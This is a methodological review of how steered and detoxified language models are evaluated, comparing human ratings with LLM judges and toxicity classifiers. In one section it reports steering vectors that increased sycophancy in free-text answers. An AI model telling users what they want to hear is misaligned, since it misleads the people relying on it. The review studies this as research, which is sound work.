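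The classifier made a different kind of error with joy. It found almost none in the unsteered texts, whereas readers gave them about 2.5 points for joy, more than for any other emotion. The unsteered account of the 1980s family, for example, is cheerful. Perhaps the classifier counted such writing as neutral, but the paper doesn't report its neutral scores. The classifier's scores for joy and disgust both rose from very low to nearly the maximum, which makes the two vectors look about equally effective. Readers' ratings rose by at most 2.06 points for joy and 4.11 for disgust. A model whose tone is already friendly has less room to become more joyful, and the classifier didn't show this because it scored the unsteered texts too low for joy.

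At high strengths, the classifier's scores for disgust, fear and joy came close to 1, while no average human rating reached 5 out of 7. Diallo and colleagues suggest that people avoid the top of the scale, but the standard deviations point to another explanation. For disgust at λ = 0.25, the mean was 4.54 and the standard deviation 2.52. Ratings spread evenly across the scale would have a standard deviation of about 2.02. Many ratings must therefore have been near one end or the other, whereas cautious raters would avoid the ends. Some readers apparently found the texts intensely disgusting and others hardly at all, or the steering worked much better on some prompts than on others. The classifier's average score near 1 suggests that its scores varied much less.

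### What the correlation of .776 measures

The abstract reports "strong alignment between human and model-based quality ratings", with a mean correlation of .776, and concludes that automatic scores can stand in for perceived quality. In the body of the paper, however, .776 is the mean of six correlations between the emotion classifier and the human emotion ratings, and doesn't measure text quality. Diallo and colleagues report no correlation for comprehensibility. Instead, they rescale each measure's curve to its maximum and observe that the human and model scores begin to fall at about the same steering strength. This is useful evidence that the Llama model can detect the point where its own texts deteriorate, but it doesn't measure how closely the model's ratings agree with the human ones.

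Each of the six correlations is between two series of eight averages, with one average per steering strength in each series. Before calculating r, the researchers averaged the classifier's target-emotion scores over all prompts and the human ratings over all prompts and participants. The correlation was .985 for disgust, .973 for fear, .971 for sadness, .813 for joy, .758 for anger and .157 for surprise. The low value for surprise is weak evidence about the classifier, because steering hardly changed that emotion and there was no trend to detect. The mean of the other five correlations is .90.

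Such high values would be impressive if they were hard to achieve, but λ achieves them too. The steering strength is just a setting that the researchers chose, and it contains no information about what any text says. Correlating it with the published human averages gives the right-hand column:

| Target emotion | Classifier and human averages | λ and human averages |
|---|---|---|
| Disgust | .985 | .971 |
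| Fear | .973 | .975 |
| Sadness | .971 | .977 |
| Joy | .813 | .804 |
| Anger | .758 | .955 |

On average, λ correlates with the human ratings slightly better than the classifier does (.94 against .90), and for anger it does much better. The comparison still has some value, because a classifier that failed to respond to an emotion would correlate poorly, as this one did for anger. But a high correlation shows only that the classifier's average score rises as steering gets stronger. Almost any measure that rises with λ would correlate strongly with human ratings that also rise with λ.

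A small invented example shows how much averages can hide. Suppose a model writes four texts at each of three strengths:

| Strength | Human ratings | Classifier scores | Human mean | Classifier mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1, 1, 3, 3 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.1, 0.3 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Medium | 3, 3, 5, 5 | 0.4, 0.6, 0.4, 0.6 | 4 | 0.5 |
| High | 5, 5, 7, 7 | 0.7, 0.9, 0.7, 0.9 | 6 | 0.8 |

The two columns of means lie exactly on a straight line, so their correlation is 1. Within each strength, the correlation is 0. For the four weakly steered texts, the human ratings differ from their mean by −1, −1, 1 and 1, and the classifier scores differ from theirs by −0.1, 0.1, −0.1 and 0.1. The products of these differences are 0.1, −0.1, −0.1 and 0.1, which add up to zero. Using the classifier to pick the more emotional of two texts at the same strength would be no better than chance.

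Comparing single texts doesn't fully solve the problem if the comparison mixes strengths. The correlation across all twelve texts in the example comes entirely from differences between strengths, yet at .79 it is high enough that many researchers would accept it as good item-level agreement. To test whether a scorer can tell texts apart by their content, researchers have to calculate the correlation within each strength or otherwise account for λ.

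The real classifier almost certainly does better than the one in the example. It reached 66% accuracy on labelled texts, which would be impossible if it couldn't tell individual texts apart. But the published averages don't show how much better it does on steered text. Ten people rated every text and the classifier scored it too, so Diallo and colleagues could find out by calculating the correlation between ratings and scores across the 19 texts for each emotion and strength, then averaging the results.

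Yong and colleagues did compare scores for single texts, though with an LLM judge (GPT-4o) instead of a classifier. Two graduate-level annotators rated ten responses for each of eight emotions, without knowing which model had written them or whether it had been steered. The judge's scores correlated with the mean of the annotators' ratings at .752 on average, ranging from .574 for sadness to .890 for surprise. On sadness, the annotators agreed with each other much better (.841) than the judge agreed with them, so unclear texts are probably not the main reason for the low correlation. With only ten responses, though, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of .574 runs from about −.1 to .9. The sample may also have mixed steering strengths, which would raise the correlations as in the example.

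The classifier's average followed the human average closely, so it can be used to estimate where the effect of a fear vector levels off. But it is a poor basis for comparing how well different emotions respond to steering, as the results for joy and anger show. There is also no evidence yet that the classifier can safely decide which individual steered answers a user should see.

### What the effect sizes refer to

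The abstract reports the strongest effects for disgust (.616) and fear (.540) in a sentence about moderate steering strengths. These numbers don't measure the effect of increasing λ, though a reader could easily think they do.

Diallo and colleagues used an analysis of variance, which divides the variation in ratings among possible sources. They ran one for each rating scale, so the analysis for disgust uses the disgust ratings of all 48 texts, including those steered towards joy or fear. The effect size is partial eta squared, which compares the variation due to one source with the unexplained variation:

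$$\eta_p^2 = \frac{SS_{\text{effect}}}{SS_{\text{effect}} + SS_{\text{error}}}$$

Here SS is a sum of squares, which measures variation. The .616 for disgust is the value for the target emotion. It means that disgust ratings depended heavily on whether the model had been steered towards disgust or something else, averaged over all eight strengths. The value is .291 for λ and .238 for the interaction between target emotion and λ. Joy had the largest effect by the abstract's measure, at .618, but the abstract leaves it out.

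The value for λ averages over all six target emotions, so it isn't quite the effect of stronger steering towards disgust either. This averaging can be misleading, as the ratings for fear show. In texts steered towards fear, the average fear rating rose from 0.85 to 4.80. But steering towards joy made the texts less frightening, and over all six targets the average rose only from 0.94 to 1.64. The effect size for λ is therefore only .113, although the fear vector was one of the most effective in the study. The interaction comes closest to measuring whether an emotion grows with λ specifically when it is the target. It was largest for disgust (.238) and fear (.179), followed by joy (.125), anger (.117), sadness (.098) and surprise (.013). The abstract's ranking of disgust and fear is therefore reasonable, but its numbers make the effect of adjusting λ look much larger than it was.

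The pattern reverses for comprehensibility, with .488 for λ and .346 for the target emotion. Stronger steering tends to make texts harder to understand whatever the target emotion, so the average over all six emotions is more informative here.

All the effects, even those for surprise, were statistically significant (p < .001), but with so many ratings, very small differences can reach significance. The analysis also treats the 190 readers as the sample, although groups of ten read the same texts. The results are therefore evidence that other readers would respond similarly to these texts, but weaker evidence that the effects would be the same for 19 different prompts.

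### How far the results apply

Diallo and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They tested one model family and one way of steering, and the unequal numbers of Reddit comments may have influenced the vectors. All the prompts were single requests, so the study can't show how a steered tone comes across over a conversation. Ratings also varied considerably from person to person, and the results describe trends across the whole group.

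The researchers expect similar results for other reasonable choices of layers if λ is tuned carefully, partly because Konen and colleagues could identify a text's style from the activations of most layers. That finding shows where a model represents style, which helps in choosing layers, but it doesn't show whether readers would notice the same side effects if only a few layers were steered. The effects might also be smaller in a typical model, because the researchers picked this Llama variant for how well it responded to steering. The abstract says that moving from Alpaca to Llama 3 made steering more consistent, but the participants rated no texts from Alpaca.

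The paper's claim to be the first human evaluation of activation steering is somewhat too broad. Diallo and colleagues published the paper in *IEEE Access* on 3 November 2025 and wrote in the introduction that "all works on activation steering lack a human evaluation". Six months earlier, in *Steerable Chatbots*, Bo, Passarella-Ward and colleagues (2025) had described a study in which 14 people used chatbots with activation steering for everyday planning, such as choosing a restaurant. In October 2025, Wang and colleagues reported manually checking the labels that GPT-4o-mini gave to their emotion-steered texts, although they did this to check the scorer, not to study readers.

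Human evaluation of closely related methods goes back further. *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019) steered GPT-2 by repeatedly adjusting its stored internal states towards a topic or sentiment, using a small attribute model to determine the direction. Three annotators judged each pair of texts without knowing which method had produced them. Adjusting the internal states raised the share of texts on the intended topic from 11.1% to 46.9% and lowered average fluency from 3.60 to 3.39 out of 5. The method doesn't use a fixed steering vector, so whether it counts as activation steering depends partly on the definition.

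The abstract makes the narrower claim that this is the first human evaluation of activation steering "concerning the emotional tone" of the output. That may well be right for steering vectors and specific emotions. The study is also far larger than the one with 14 chatbot users, and people rated six emotions in every text instead of only the intended one. Without ratings for the other five emotions, the texts steered towards anger would have looked moderately successful, and nobody would have known that readers found almost as much disgust as anger in them.

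## Human checks of LLM judges in steering research

Few steering studies have nearly as many readers as the emotion study, which had 190. More often, researchers have an LLM judge score every text and ask a few people to rate a small sample as a check. In papers from 2025 and 2026, these checks mostly support the judge's ranking of methods and its scores for obvious traits, but give less support to its estimates of effect size and its scores for subtle style. The raters also usually work from the judge's rubric, so they can't report side effects that the rubric leaves out.

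### Seven checks compared

The studies steered models towards very different things. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* steered them towards topics such as fishing, islands or dog training. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to make a model write requests like a human user, because simulated users tend to sound like AI assistants. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested published steering vectors for hallucination, refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

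*Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (Zeng, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) steers models that produce both text and images, for example from sad towards happy. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 concepts to study why steering works on some prompts and fails on others. The table also includes the personality study by Feng and colleagues and the emotion vectors of Yong and colleagues.

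| Study | Raters | Texts | Blind to | Statistic | Agreement with the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* | 23, mostly one per text | 296 | Method | Spearman | .55 topic, .55 relevance, .19 fluency |
| Jeong and colleagues | 30, six per text | 200 | Not stated | Spearman | .80 |
| Gao, Peng and colleagues | 2, plus an adjudicator | 180 | Model, strength, judges' scores | Pearson | .93 |
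| Zeng and colleagues | Three per pair | 320 pairs | Strength, which output was steered | Cohen's κ | .62 |
| Feng and colleagues | 3 experts | 200 | Strength, judge's scores | Correlation | About .91 |
| Gao, Zhang and colleagues | 1 | 102 | Not stated | Accuracy | 94% |
| Yong and colleagues | 2 | 80 | Model, steering | Correlation | .75 on average |

The last column mixes statistics with different scales. The published error rates imply that the 94% accuracy is equivalent to a κ of about .9, which can be compared with the .62. But the two tasks weren't equally hard. The annotator for Gao, Zhang and colleagues sorted outputs into normal, related to the target concept, or corrupted. The judge had labelled half of the sample corrupted, and nonsense is easy to recognise. On the other half, the annotator still agreed with about 90% of the judge's labels.

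The raters for Zeng and colleagues saw a steered and an unsteered output side by side and chose which showed more of a quality, such as happiness, or called it a tie. The researchers randomly picked which end of the scale to ask about, so a judge couldn't score well just by spotting the output that looked steered. They told the judge to call a tie unless the difference was obvious at a glance, and people probably draw that line in different places. Half of the pairs were images, and the paper gives a single κ of .62 for text and images combined, so agreement on text alone could be higher or lower. The paper also gives no κ between the human raters, which would help show whether .62 is close to the best a judge could do.

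### Order and direction

The judges did best at ranking methods. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* compared five methods, one of which was no steering, on ten topics with six prompts each. Each method generated one response per prompt, and four responses dropped out, leaving 296. Each rater read 17 or 18 responses and scored them from 0 to 2 on fluency, relevance to the request and presence of the topic. The researchers combined the three scores with AxBench's harmonic mean, which is low if any score is low. On this measure, people and the judge ranked the five methods identically.

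That would happen by chance only once in 120 times, but the test was easier than those odds imply. The paper's own method scored 1.01 and the runner-up no more than 0.66, while the unsteered model was presumably last. Only the order of the middle three methods was really in doubt, and a random guess would get it right one time in six. People and the judge could still disagree about two methods with similar scores, which is the comparison many papers depend on.

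Jeong and colleagues compared steering strengths. They gave a model task goals such as "Assemble a piece of flat-pack furniture" and had it write a request to an assistant. Thirty people rated 200 of these requests, 50 at each of four strengths, from 1 to 5 on brevity, informality and information pacing. Information pacing is high when a message gives only the immediate need and leaves the details for later. The average over the three scales rose with each increase in strength, from 2.23 to 3.77 for people and from 1.63 to 3.39 for the LLM judge. The participants' pay totalled £162, so even a small team could probably afford a check like this.

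Gao, Peng and colleagues had three LLM judges score 918 free-text answers from 0 to 10 and used the median. Two volunteers scored 180 of the answers, which covered two Llama 2 models, three behaviours and three settings (steered away from the behaviour, unsteered and steered towards it). The volunteers differed by three points or more on 17 answers, and one of the paper's authors decided those scores without knowing the setting. The human and LLM scores changed in the same direction in 10 of 12 comparisons between steered and unsteered answers. Each comparison used only ten prompts, and the average effect on refusal over the full set of answers was close to zero, so the two mismatches may be noise.

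This check was useful because two automated measures disagreed. The original evaluation of these vectors used multiple-choice questions and measured how much steering raised the probability of the answer letter for the target behaviour. By that measure, steering strongly increased refusal in both models and slightly reduced sycophancy. In free text, the judges found no increase in refusal (−0.13 points) and a clear increase in sycophancy (1.11 points). The human ratings closely matched the judges' scores, so the free-text result is better evidence of how the models write.

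Another experiment in the same paper suggests why multiple choice can mislead. Gao, Peng and colleagues built vectors from questions about social norms in which A meant taboo, B normal and C expected. They then gave the letters new meanings but kept the vectors fixed. On average over four models, steering towards "expected" still mostly favoured C, even when C meant something else. On a different dataset of social judgements, however, steering followed the meaning more than the letter.

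### The size of an effect

A judge can get the direction right and still misjudge how much changed. These are the increases that Jeong and colleagues found between no steering and a strength of 0.3:

| Scale | Increase in human ratings | Increase in judge's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Brevity | 1.86 | 2.38 |
| Information pacing | 1.60 | 2.42 |
| Informality | 1.14 | 0.48 |
| Average | 1.54 | 1.76 |

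The averages are fairly close only because the errors partly cancel. The judge overstated the increase in information pacing by half and understated the increase in informality by more than half. A team that relied on the judge would probably have concluded that the steered model still wrote too formally and tried to fix that, although people had noticed the messages becoming much more casual.

The judge's informality scores may also be unstable. At a steering strength of 0.3, they averaged 1.50 in the human check and 3.66 in the paper's main results for the same model and layer but different requests. The different requests could explain some of this gap, but it is large for a five-point scale.

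In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, the LLM judge scored fluency 0.33 points lower than people did on a scale from 0 to 2. People gave 77% of the responses the top score, while the judge gave it to at most 41%. The researchers suggest that people inferred meaning that the responses left unstated and overlooked endings cut off by the length limit.

A constant offset does little harm when researchers compare methods, but it matters when they set a threshold. In the same paper's emotion and personality experiments, the researchers counted only settings that the same judge model, given a different prompt, scored above 85 out of 100 for fluency and relevance. If the judge was too strict there as well, readers might have accepted stronger steering than the threshold allowed.

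### Agreement on single texts

A judge used to filter individual answers needs to agree with people on each text. Jeong and colleagues found that judge scores correlated with human ratings at .80 for brevity and .75 for information pacing, but only .44 for informality. People also agreed with each other least on informality, so the human ratings may be too noisy for any judge to match.

The published figures allow a rough test of this. Kendall's W measures how far several raters put the same texts in the same order, on a scale from 0 to 1. For m raters, it gives the average Spearman correlation between two of them, $\bar r$, and from that the reliability R of their mean rating:

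$$\bar r = \frac{mW - 1}{m - 1} \qquad R = \frac{m\,\bar r}{1 + (m-1)\,\bar r}$$

With six raters and a W of .43 for informality, $\bar r$ is .32 and R is .74. A judge that measured informality perfectly should correlate with the human mean at about the square root of R, or .86. This is approximate because the second formula treats ranks like ordinary scores, but the judge's .44 is so far below .86 that noisy ratings can't be the main reason. A more likely reason is that the judge hardly used the scale. Its average informality score stayed between 1.02 and 1.50 across the four strengths, so it must have given many requests the same score and couldn't rank those against each other.

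*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* reports a correlation of .19 for fluency, which is harder to interpret. The researchers attribute it to the judge's strictness and the large share of top human ratings. Strictness alone wouldn't lower a rank correlation, but the large share of top ratings does, because it leaves most of the texts tied. A rough calculation from the published counts gives a maximum of about .5, even for a judge whose order never contradicted people's, and .19 is well below that.

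But the human raters didn't agree much with each other either. Where several people rated the same response, their fluency scores matched exactly 71% of the time. If about 77% of ratings are top scores, chance would produce a match roughly 63% of the time, so κ is only about .2. The paper reports .78 on a different statistic, Gwet's AC2, which gives much more credit for agreement when most ratings fall in one category. With a three-point scale and only one rater for 202 of the 296 responses, the study can't show whether the judge was worse at rating fluency than a second person would have been.

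Gao, Peng and colleagues do report how well people agreed. The two volunteers' scores correlated at .930, and the judges' scores correlated with the final human scores at .927. If the judges were as good as a person, the second figure should be higher than the first, because it compares the median of three judges with what was usually the mean of two people, and both of these are steadier than a single rater's score. A third volunteer as consistent as the first two would have had scores that correlated with the mean of the others at about .95, so the panel of judges did very well, but slightly worse than one more careful reader would have.

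Agreement varied by behaviour. Pearson correlations were .96 for hallucination, .94 for sycophancy and .88 for refusal, but the Spearman correlation for refusal was only .65. This is probably because most answers scored near zero and a few were outright refusals. The judges could easily separate those two groups but were less reliable at ordering answers within them. There may be a similar pattern in the labels from Gao, Zhang and colleagues. The annotator rejected 16% of the judge's "normal" labels but only 4% of its "target concept" labels and 2% of its "corrupted" labels, so the judge may sometimes have missed faint traces of a concept.

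Judges seem to be better at overt traits than at subtle ones, but this is partly due to the choice of texts. A correlation tends to be higher when the texts differ widely. In the personality study by Feng and colleagues, the judge's score for "careless" rose from 2.8 to 96.2 out of 100 as the steering coefficient went from 0 to 2. Almost any competent scorer would agree with experts about texts that far apart. The score for "dependable" stayed between 92.7 and 93.7 over the same range, because the model already sounded dependable without steering. A correlation for that trait alone would probably be much lower, even if the judge were just as accurate.

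Sadness is one exception. It is hardly a subtle matter of style, but it had the lowest correlation in the small study by Yong and colleagues. This is a reason to check a judge on each attribute separately instead of trusting it because it did well on others.

### Which texts people read

A human check supports an LLM judge only on the kind of text that people rated. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, raters saw each method at its best settings, and the researchers had used the judge's scores to choose the steering strength. This is a reasonable way to verify the paper's results, but it can't show whether people would have preferred a weaker setting because the text read better.

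The researchers also left out concepts such as punctuation marks, since successful steering towards these looks the same as broken text. Sparing the raters these texts was reasonable, but a judge could easily get them wrong. The human check covered only single responses from one of the paper's four benchmarks. Only the judge scored the 20-turn conversations. By its scores, the share of replies that were both fluent and on topic fell from 93% to 80% for the new method and from 36% to 10% for contrastive activation addition. The initial gap between the methods is large enough that the judge probably ranked them correctly, but nobody has checked whether people would see the same decline.

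Jeong and colleagues stopped at a strength of 0.3 because stronger steering made the messages extremely short and close to a copy of the task text. The judge's average score still rose from 3.39 to 3.65 when the strength went from 0.3 to 0.4, even though the overlap between the messages and the task text rose from .63 to .71, where 1 means complete reuse. If the researchers had chosen the strength by the judge's score alone, they would have picked the worse setting. They avoided this by measuring the overlap and looking at the texts. The human ratings played no part, as they cover no strength above 0.3.

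Pooling all strengths can hide a judge's errors at one strength, even when people have rated texts at every strength. A judge that labels 95% of texts correctly at three strengths but only 60% at the strongest still has an overall accuracy of 86% if each strength has the same number of texts. Many papers would report that as good agreement. The correlation of .80 in the role-vector study also pools four strengths, so some of it comes from the strength setting, as in the emotion study. Reporting the correlation separately for each strength would require no new ratings.

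### What a shared rubric leaves out

When people and an LLM judge use the same rubric, their agreement shows whether the judge applies it as people would, but not whether the rubric covers what people notice. A high correlation with human ratings is easy to mistake for evidence that the steered texts come across to readers as intended.

AxBench's rubric reserves the top score for a concept with "more natural integration" into the text. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* reports that raters who saw this wording lowered their scores when a concept didn't suit the request, for example when fishing turned up in an answer about something else. The researchers therefore told raters to "Ignore whether the concept belongs there." This was sensible for testing the judge, because the benchmark tests whether steering can put concepts into unrelated answers. But the mismatch the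 raters noticed would bother many users, and the new instruction kept it out of the concept score.

The relevance score could still reflect some of the reaction. People rated responses from the paper's own method less relevant than the unsteered model's on 41% of the prompts, and less fluent on 33%. Relevance means only that the response is about the right topic, so a response could get the top score on all three scales and still seem strange.

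Other studies have similar gaps. Jeong and colleagues told participants to rate how human-like each message felt, but the only scales were brevity, informality and information pacing. A message could score 5 on all three and still not sound human. The instructions mention only the request itself, so participants probably couldn't tell when a message repeated the task text. Zeng and colleagues instructed the judge to ignore style, grammar and quality. Human raters chose between A, B and a tie, so they couldn't report that the happier text was also repetitive. The researchers measured fluency separately, but they used the LLM judge and describe no human check.

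If people and the judge do different tasks, shared rubric wording can't produce agreement between them. *Line of Sight* (Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2025) steered a model that describes images and had GPT-4o-mini rate its answers for coherence and for how far they had moved towards the target. To check the coherence ratings, human graders chose the more grammatical of two answers. To check the steering ratings, they picked the most fitting of four possible subjects for an answer. Both sets of choices correlated strongly with the judge's scores, which is better evidence than if people and the judge had used the same rubric.

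Even so, the graders could only choose from the labels the researchers offered. When Rajaram and colleagues steered a picture of hay bales on a farm towards "pizza", the model described a picnic. A grader would presumably choose "pizza" from the four labels, and the answer would count as a success. The grader's choice would not show that the model had kept the outdoor setting and invented a new scene to fit the food. The researchers discovered this by reading the outputs.

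Comparing steered text with real human behaviour tests the rubric more directly. Jeong and colleagues hid the last user message in 998 real conversations, had GPT-5 guess it, and had the judge score both versions. The real message scored higher in 63% of cases, the two tied in 25%, and the guess scored higher in 12%. The three scales therefore capture part of what distinguishes real users from simulated ones. The researchers also compared steered models in longer simulated conversations with records of real students. Steering exaggerated the behaviour by 17.9 percentage points on average, which a scale on which more is always better can't detect.

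The simplest remedy is to ask raters an open-ended question. The rating forms for the contrastive covariance, role-vector and cross-modal studies have no space for comments. Gao, Peng and colleagues asked their volunteers to mark the passage that supported each score, which helps to explain a rating but still directs attention to the one behaviour on the form. Researchers could instead show people a few dozen steered and unsteered texts, without saying which is which, and ask what stands out before introducing any scale. Qualities that people mention mainly about the steered texts could become new scales for both people and the judge.

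## Toxicity reduction judged by a classifier and by annotators

Before LLM judges became common, researchers who wanted to make language models less toxic relied mainly on a single classifier, Perspective API. In 2021, Welbl and colleagues compared its scores with human ratings. Average toxicity fell on both measures, but after strong toxicity reduction, most texts that the classifier still scored as highly toxic were not toxic according to human raters. The models had also become worse at handling text by and about minority groups, which neither set of toxicity scores showed.

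### One classifier and one benchmark

Perspective's toxicity score, from 0 to 1, is the classifier's confidence that a text is toxic. Jigsaw, its developer, defines toxic text as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. The service took about a tenth of a second per text and handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. Of the 241 papers that Hartmann and colleagues reviewed, 61 used Perspective to evaluate language models, 29 to filter training data and 50 to study online discussions. Another 83 tested it against other classifiers or labelled data, and 18 were critiques.

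Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) built the benchmark *RealToxicityPrompts* around the Perspective classifier. They took 100,000 sentences from web pages, 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's toxicity scale, and cut each sentence in half. The model being tested continues each first half 25 times, writing up to 20 tokens each time. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over prompts. Probability of toxicity is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 texts scores above 0.5.

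The second metric is easy to misread. If each text has the same chance p of scoring above 0.5, then

$$\text{probability of toxicity} = 1 - (1-p)^{25}$$

GPT-2 had a probability of toxicity of .48 on nontoxic prompts. This metric is the chance that the classifier flags at least one of 25 continuations of a prompt, so flagging only 2.6% of continuations is enough to produce that score. The metric also magnifies classifier errors. A model that never wrote anything toxic would still score .40 if the classifier wrongly flagged 2% of its texts.

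Three of the researchers checked Perspective by judging the toxicity of 100 human-written web documents and 100 GPT-2 texts. Their judgements correlated with Perspective's scores at .83 for the human-written documents and .65 for the GPT-2 texts. The samples are small, but Perspective was probably less accurate on generated text even before anyone had tried to make that text less toxic.

### Three ways of reducing toxicity

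Welbl and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of web text, and tested three methods on it:

- Training-data filtering removes documents that Perspective scores above a threshold, before training starts. The strictest threshold, 0.05, left only 22% of the documents.
- Output filtering generates up to four texts and returns the first one that a separate toxicity classifier, built on the language model BERT, scores below 0.01. If none qualifies, it returns the one with the lowest score.
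- PPLM, the method from *Plug and Play Language Models*, adjusts the model's stored internal states before each token, here in whichever direction lowers a toxicity classifier's score.

PPLM, the most similar of these to a steering vector, also keeps the output close to what the unmodified model would have written. According to the 2019 paper, the output would otherwise be "unrealistic adversarial or fooling examples", meaning text that satisfies the classifier but that nobody would write.

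The table gives the probability of toxicity for the main settings:

| Method | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | .44 | .87 |
| PPLM | .25 | .76 |
| Training-data filtering (0.05) | .17 | .41 |
| Output filtering | .05 | .31 |
| All three combined | .01 | .08 |

By the formula above, .01 corresponds to about one flagged text in 2,500. At that rate, even very rare classifier errors could account for most of the flags, so the researchers turned to human ratings.

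### What the annotators found

The researchers selected about 300 texts for each setting, and at least three people from a pool of 49 rated each text. The texts could be up to 100 tokens long, because 20 tokens often gave too little context. Annotators chose from "very toxic", "toxic", "not toxic" and "not sure". The researchers then dropped the few "not sure" answers and combined the two toxic labels.

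Most texts from the detoxified models had low scores, so the researchers included extra texts with high scores and weighted the averages to compensate. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement among any number of raters and is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was a modest .49 for the unmodified model. The instructions did not specify how to rate cases such as sarcasm, quoted insults or rudeness about Nazis.

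The annotators and the classifier also had slightly different tasks. Annotators judged the continuation in light of the prompt. For example, they were instructed to count "in nice houses" as toxic if it completed a sentence about what poor people don't deserve. Perspective scored the continuation alone, so some disagreement was inevitable.

Methods with lower average Perspective scores mostly also had lower average toxicity ratings from annotators. The classifier alone would have been enough to tell whether these methods reduce toxicity.

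Among texts with Perspective scores above 0.75, however, people considered fewer and fewer toxic as toxicity reduction got stronger, and after the strongest measures most were false positives. The paper prints several of these from the model with both kinds of filtering. A review of a lemony drink scored 0.89, an advertisement for music software called "Idiot B+" scored 0.81, and a course offering lessons on the double bass and bassoon scored 0.95. When the researchers combined all three methods and generated continuations for 35,000 prompts, they found only three texts in the top score range, so there is the least evidence about false positives for the strongest method.

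Rating toxic text can affect annotators' well-being, a problem that emotion studies mostly avoid. About 62% of the annotators reported at some point that the work affected them more than similar tasks without toxic text. The researchers had capped the share of texts with toxicity scores above 0.5 at 30% and let people switch to other work.

### Rarer toxicity or a biased classifier?

Two things probably contribute to the false positives. One is the falling base rate of toxic text, which by itself raises the share of flags that are false. The other is that the classifier reacts to certain harmless words, especially names for minority groups. Jigsaw's own early tests found that "I am a gay man" scored as toxic.

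Welbl and colleagues found that 30.2% of the texts scoring above 0.5 from the most strictly filtered model contained the word "gay", compared with 4.1% for the unfiltered model. This increase isn't good evidence that filtering made the classifier's errors worse, because a fall in the total number of flagged texts could also produce it. If the number of flagged texts with "gay" stayed the same while the total fell to about a seventh, the share would rise from 4.1% to about 30%. By the formula above, the published metrics imply that the total fell by a factor of between 3 and 11, depending on the length of the texts and the type of prompt.

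The unfiltered model's output gives better evidence that the classifier was biased from the start. The word "gay" appeared in 0.7% of all texts but 4.1% of the flagged ones. Some of this excess could be real toxicity, because models learn abuse of gay people from the web. One of the researchers read 50 of the texts and judged 32% to be false positives, 34% toxic and 34% unclear. The 30.2% therefore shouldn't be read as a false positive rate.

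The base rate mainly affects how many flags are false, while bias affects which texts the classifier flags. Neither explains everything, since the drink review and the bassoon course don't mention any group. We also can't tell from the published results whether the classifier's false positive rate changed after filtering. To show that, the researchers would have to report the share of non-toxic texts that Perspective flagged before and after filtering, separately for texts with and without identity terms. They may have enough ratings for a rough estimate, though not for rare terms.

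A second classifier could have caught some of the errors. With the strictest training-data filter, the rank correlation with human ratings fell from .49 to .30 for Perspective's scores, but only from .59 to .54 for the BERT classifier's. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Perspective, because the researchers had picked texts with high Perspective scores, which selects for that classifier's mistakes. Still, it suggests that the two classifiers made different mistakes, even though both were trained on online comments labeled for toxicity. Running a second classifier on the highest-scoring texts takes very little compute, so it is a sensible first step before paying annotators.

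### Prompts in two dialects

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reviews research on dialect bias, including a 2019 study in which classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African-American English. The bias started with the human labels. Annotators labelled fewer tweets offensive when the researchers told them which dialect a tweet was probably in. Human ratings are therefore not automatically a neutral standard for checking a classifier.

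Welbl and colleagues used tweets in African-American English and White-aligned English as prompts and compared the continuations. The classifier rows give the probability of toxicity. The annotator rows give the average human rating of 100 texts, from 0 (not toxic) to 1 (toxic), with the standard error in brackets.

| Measure | African-American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier, unfiltered model | .72 | .59 |
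| Classifier, filtered model | .22 | .14 |
| Annotators, unfiltered model | .11 (.04) | .10 (.02) |
| Annotators, filtered model | .02 (.03) | .04 (.04) |

The paper concludes that people, unlike the classifier, found similar toxicity in both dialects, but the human ratings were too imprecise to detect a gap as small as the classifier's. The classifier's .22 and .14 can't be compared directly with the human ratings because they are chances of at least one flag in 25 texts. They correspond to about 1.0% and 0.6% of single texts, a gap of 0.4 percentage points. The human ratings differ by 2 points in the other direction, with a standard error of about 5 points. They were also too imprecise to detect the classifier's gap of about 1.5 points for the unfiltered model.

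The human ratings are too imprecise to distinguish between no difference, a gap as large as the classifier's, and a considerably larger one. Other studies give good reason to suspect dialect bias in Perspective, but this comparison adds little evidence. A useful test would need thousands of ratings, or a sample with many more toxic texts.

### What the models could no longer write

Toxicity ratings cover only the text a model produces, so they can't show what it has stopped producing or what kinds of input it can no longer process well.

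To measure this, Welbl and colleagues calculated the loss, which is high when a model gives low probability to the words that come next in a text. Before filtering, the loss was almost the same for Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors (3.414 and 3.412). Filtering the training data raised the loss more for the sentences about women than for those about men. The loss also rose more for text about minority ethnic groups than for text about European Americans, with the largest increase for Hispanic Americans, and more for tweets in African-American English than for those in White-aligned English.

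The annotators also rated whether the texts were comprehensible, grammatical and consistent with the prompt. Each of these ratings was within four percentage points of the unmodified model's, but the ratings only cover the texts the annotators saw.

The loss can miss damage as well, as Welbl and colleagues prove for a simple form of output filtering. If a filter accepts at least a share ε of the texts it is meant to reject, the loss per token on a document of n tokens rises by at most

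$$\frac{-\ln \varepsilon}{n}$$

If a filter let through only one in 100 million texts about female actors, the model would practically never write about them, yet the loss on a 100-token document would rise by no more than 0.18. The strictest training-data filter raised the loss by about that much on ordinary, non-toxic web text. A small increase in loss therefore doesn't prove that a model still covers a topic.

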